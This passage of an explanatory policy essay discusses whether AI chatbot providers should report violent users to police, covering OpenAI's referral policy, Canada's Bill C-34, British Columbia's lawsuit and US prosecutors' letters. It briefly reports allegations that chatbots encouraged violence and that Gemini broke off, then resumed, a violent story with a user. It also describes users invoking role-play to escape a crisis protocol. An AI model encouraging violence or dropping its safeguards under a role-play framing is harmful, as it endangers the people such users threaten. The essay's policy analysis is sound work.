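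For each case, the provider should record when the system flagged the user, who read which messages, what each person recommended, and why the provider acted or didn't. It should also record what the police later reported, including whether they already knew of the person. Without this information, the provider can't tell whether its threshold for acting is too high or too low.

The provider should contact the police before it closes the account, because closing it will alert the user. If the police ask it to wait, the provider can keep the account open briefly with the strictest safeguards, but the chatbot must not question the user for the police.

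### What providers have published

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It wasn't referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Its April 2026 policy is firmer: "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people.

The threshold has hardly changed since June 2025, when it was "credible and imminent", but the evidence that reviewers can accept for it has changed. That could make a large difference. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because OpenAI hasn't published the structured criteria its investigators use. The company also declined to answer Mother Jones's questions about how it assesses these cases and which experts it consults.

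Anthropic and Google are harder to compare. Both companies' general privacy terms in 2025 allowed them to disclose a user's data to protect someone's safety, but terms like these don't specify who decides, how much evidence is enough or how quickly a report goes out. These omissions matter in the Gavalas case. According to the complaint, his messages were flagged 38 times inside Google, but it is unclear whether anyone there read them or considered calling the police before he drove, allegedly armed, to the site near the airport.

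OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is a start. For the first half of the year, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports, and 28 emergency government requests for user data. It gives no number for OpenAI's reports to the police about violence. The contrast exists partly because American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find, and also because an illegal image is easier to recognise than a violent intention.

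### Objections to telling the police

Most people a provider reports will never attack anyone, even if its reviewers are very good. German told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms". A high threshold for reporting reduces false alarms but misses people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker. It is better to reduce the harm each false alarm does. A quiet conversation with a trained officer or nurse does much less harm to an innocent person than armed police at the door.

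Police visits can turn deadly, though. Officers shot and killed Alex Taylor, who was mentally ill and had a knife. Many of the people a provider might report are also unwell, and some want the police to kill them. Sending a crisis team lowers the risk, but not every town has one, and few towns would send nurses without police to someone who has written about shooting people.

Privacy is a stronger objection because it concerns everyone who uses a chatbot. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Someone with frightening thoughts that he would never act on might stop talking about them if he expects to be reported, and lose a source of help. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that Canada's proposed law, with its unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue, will lead companies to monitor more conversations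 and give more of them to the police.

Defenders of referrals can reply that providers already scan conversations, so the choice is about what to do with the few that alarm a trained reader. Providers can also limit what a report contains and publish the threshold for making one, so that users know they won't be reported to the police for thoughts alone. This only partly meets the objection, because a company that scans for attackers can later scan for something else. That risk is a good reason for outside audits and narrow rules on what a provider may report.

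Finally, reporting will certainly push some dangerous users to another company or to a model on their own computer. But most lone attackers haven't been careful about secrecy, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker went straight back to ChatGPT after losing her account.

Despite these problems, German believes the companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm. His two positions are consistent, because a chatbot that never approves of a violent plan makes its users safer without anyone reading their messages. Users would still sometimes tell such a chatbot about attacks they had planned without it, and its provider would have to decide whom to alert.

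### The law in Canada

As of 5 December 2026, no federal law in Canada required chatbot providers to report violent users to the police. Parliament was considering Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced in June. One day of public testimony remained and amendments were due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

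The bill as introduced in the Parliament of Canada wouldn't create a duty to report either. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The service would have to be available at that moment, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of hotline messages. Providers would also have to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage violence.

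The bill would require providers only to disclose how they handle referrals to the police. Each provider would submit a safety plan to a new regulator describing the criteria, "if any", it uses to decide whether to notify the police. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. Providers would also have to tell the regulator how many times they notified the police, which agencies they notified and in what circumstances. The public version of the plan would leave out the circumstances but could include the totals, which would let outsiders compare OpenAI's with Google's for the first time.

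*Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, notes that the bill wouldn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt a user who announces a murder unless some system recognises the announcement, so in practice the bill would require a kind of detection. It wouldn't require anybody to act on that detection outside the chat.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but objected that it did not require companies to report violent content to the police, CJME reported. The province had asked for a clear national threshold for reporting credible threats, according to The Raven 100.7. A single threshold would stop companies from competing to be the most discreet. But if lawmakers set that threshold at "credible and imminent", they would require every company to repeat OpenAI's mistake.

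A duty to report would also face a constitutional test. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) already lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights that the bill may affect. A mandatory rule would probably receive closer scrutiny than voluntary disclosure, because the state would be ordering companies to search for users' messages. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026) reports a separate concern from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, that platforms will suppress lawful speech to avoid fines.

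On 21 September, British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. It wants the cost of recovering from the attack, including a new school, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The local school board is also a plaintiff. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Parminder Kumar Sharma, 2026) points out that no court has ever applied the duty to warn, which is central to the case, to an AI company. Since the 1970s, Californian psychotherapists have had a comparable duty to protect people their patients threaten, but unlike AI companies, they have met the person making the threat.

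Four days after suing, British Columbia disclosed that it had asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reports. A criminal penalty would make executives take the issue seriously, but fear of it might also lead a company to report almost everyone its system flagged.

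### American states and the prosecutors' letters

New York and California require companies that operate companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law requires a company to report a user's threat against somebody else.

Officials have otherwise relied mostly on lawsuits and letters. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others for stronger safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Two members of Congress, Foushee and Thompson (2026), wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind in June about reports linking their chatbots to shootings and suicides.

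The most specific requests came on 3 December 2026 from Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition of state and local prosecutors. *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 members signed letters to ten companies and platforms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They want the companies to make chatbots refuse to give information that would facilitate gun crime, have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and refer serious threats to the police or crisis teams. They also want each company to publish its firearms policies in one place and keep auditing them.

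The prosecutors' most interesting proposal is a "crisis protocol" that would begin when a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent. The user couldn't then undo it by changing the subject or calling the conversation role-play, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). This addresses what allegedly happened with Gavalas, when Gemini broke off the story and then resumed it. Requiring both signs would also avoid triggering the protocol for most hunters and most people who are merely angry.

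A protocol triggered only by guns would miss the stabbing in Pirkkala and the crossbow case at Windsor, so a provider should include other weapons. The provider would also need a way to end the protocol when it has been triggered by mistake, perhaps through a human reviewer. Otherwise, a crime writer could lose access to the chatbot while working on a book.

The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI says it notifies the police, but this commitment is voluntary and the company can withdraw it. The letters don't change that, because they have no legal force.
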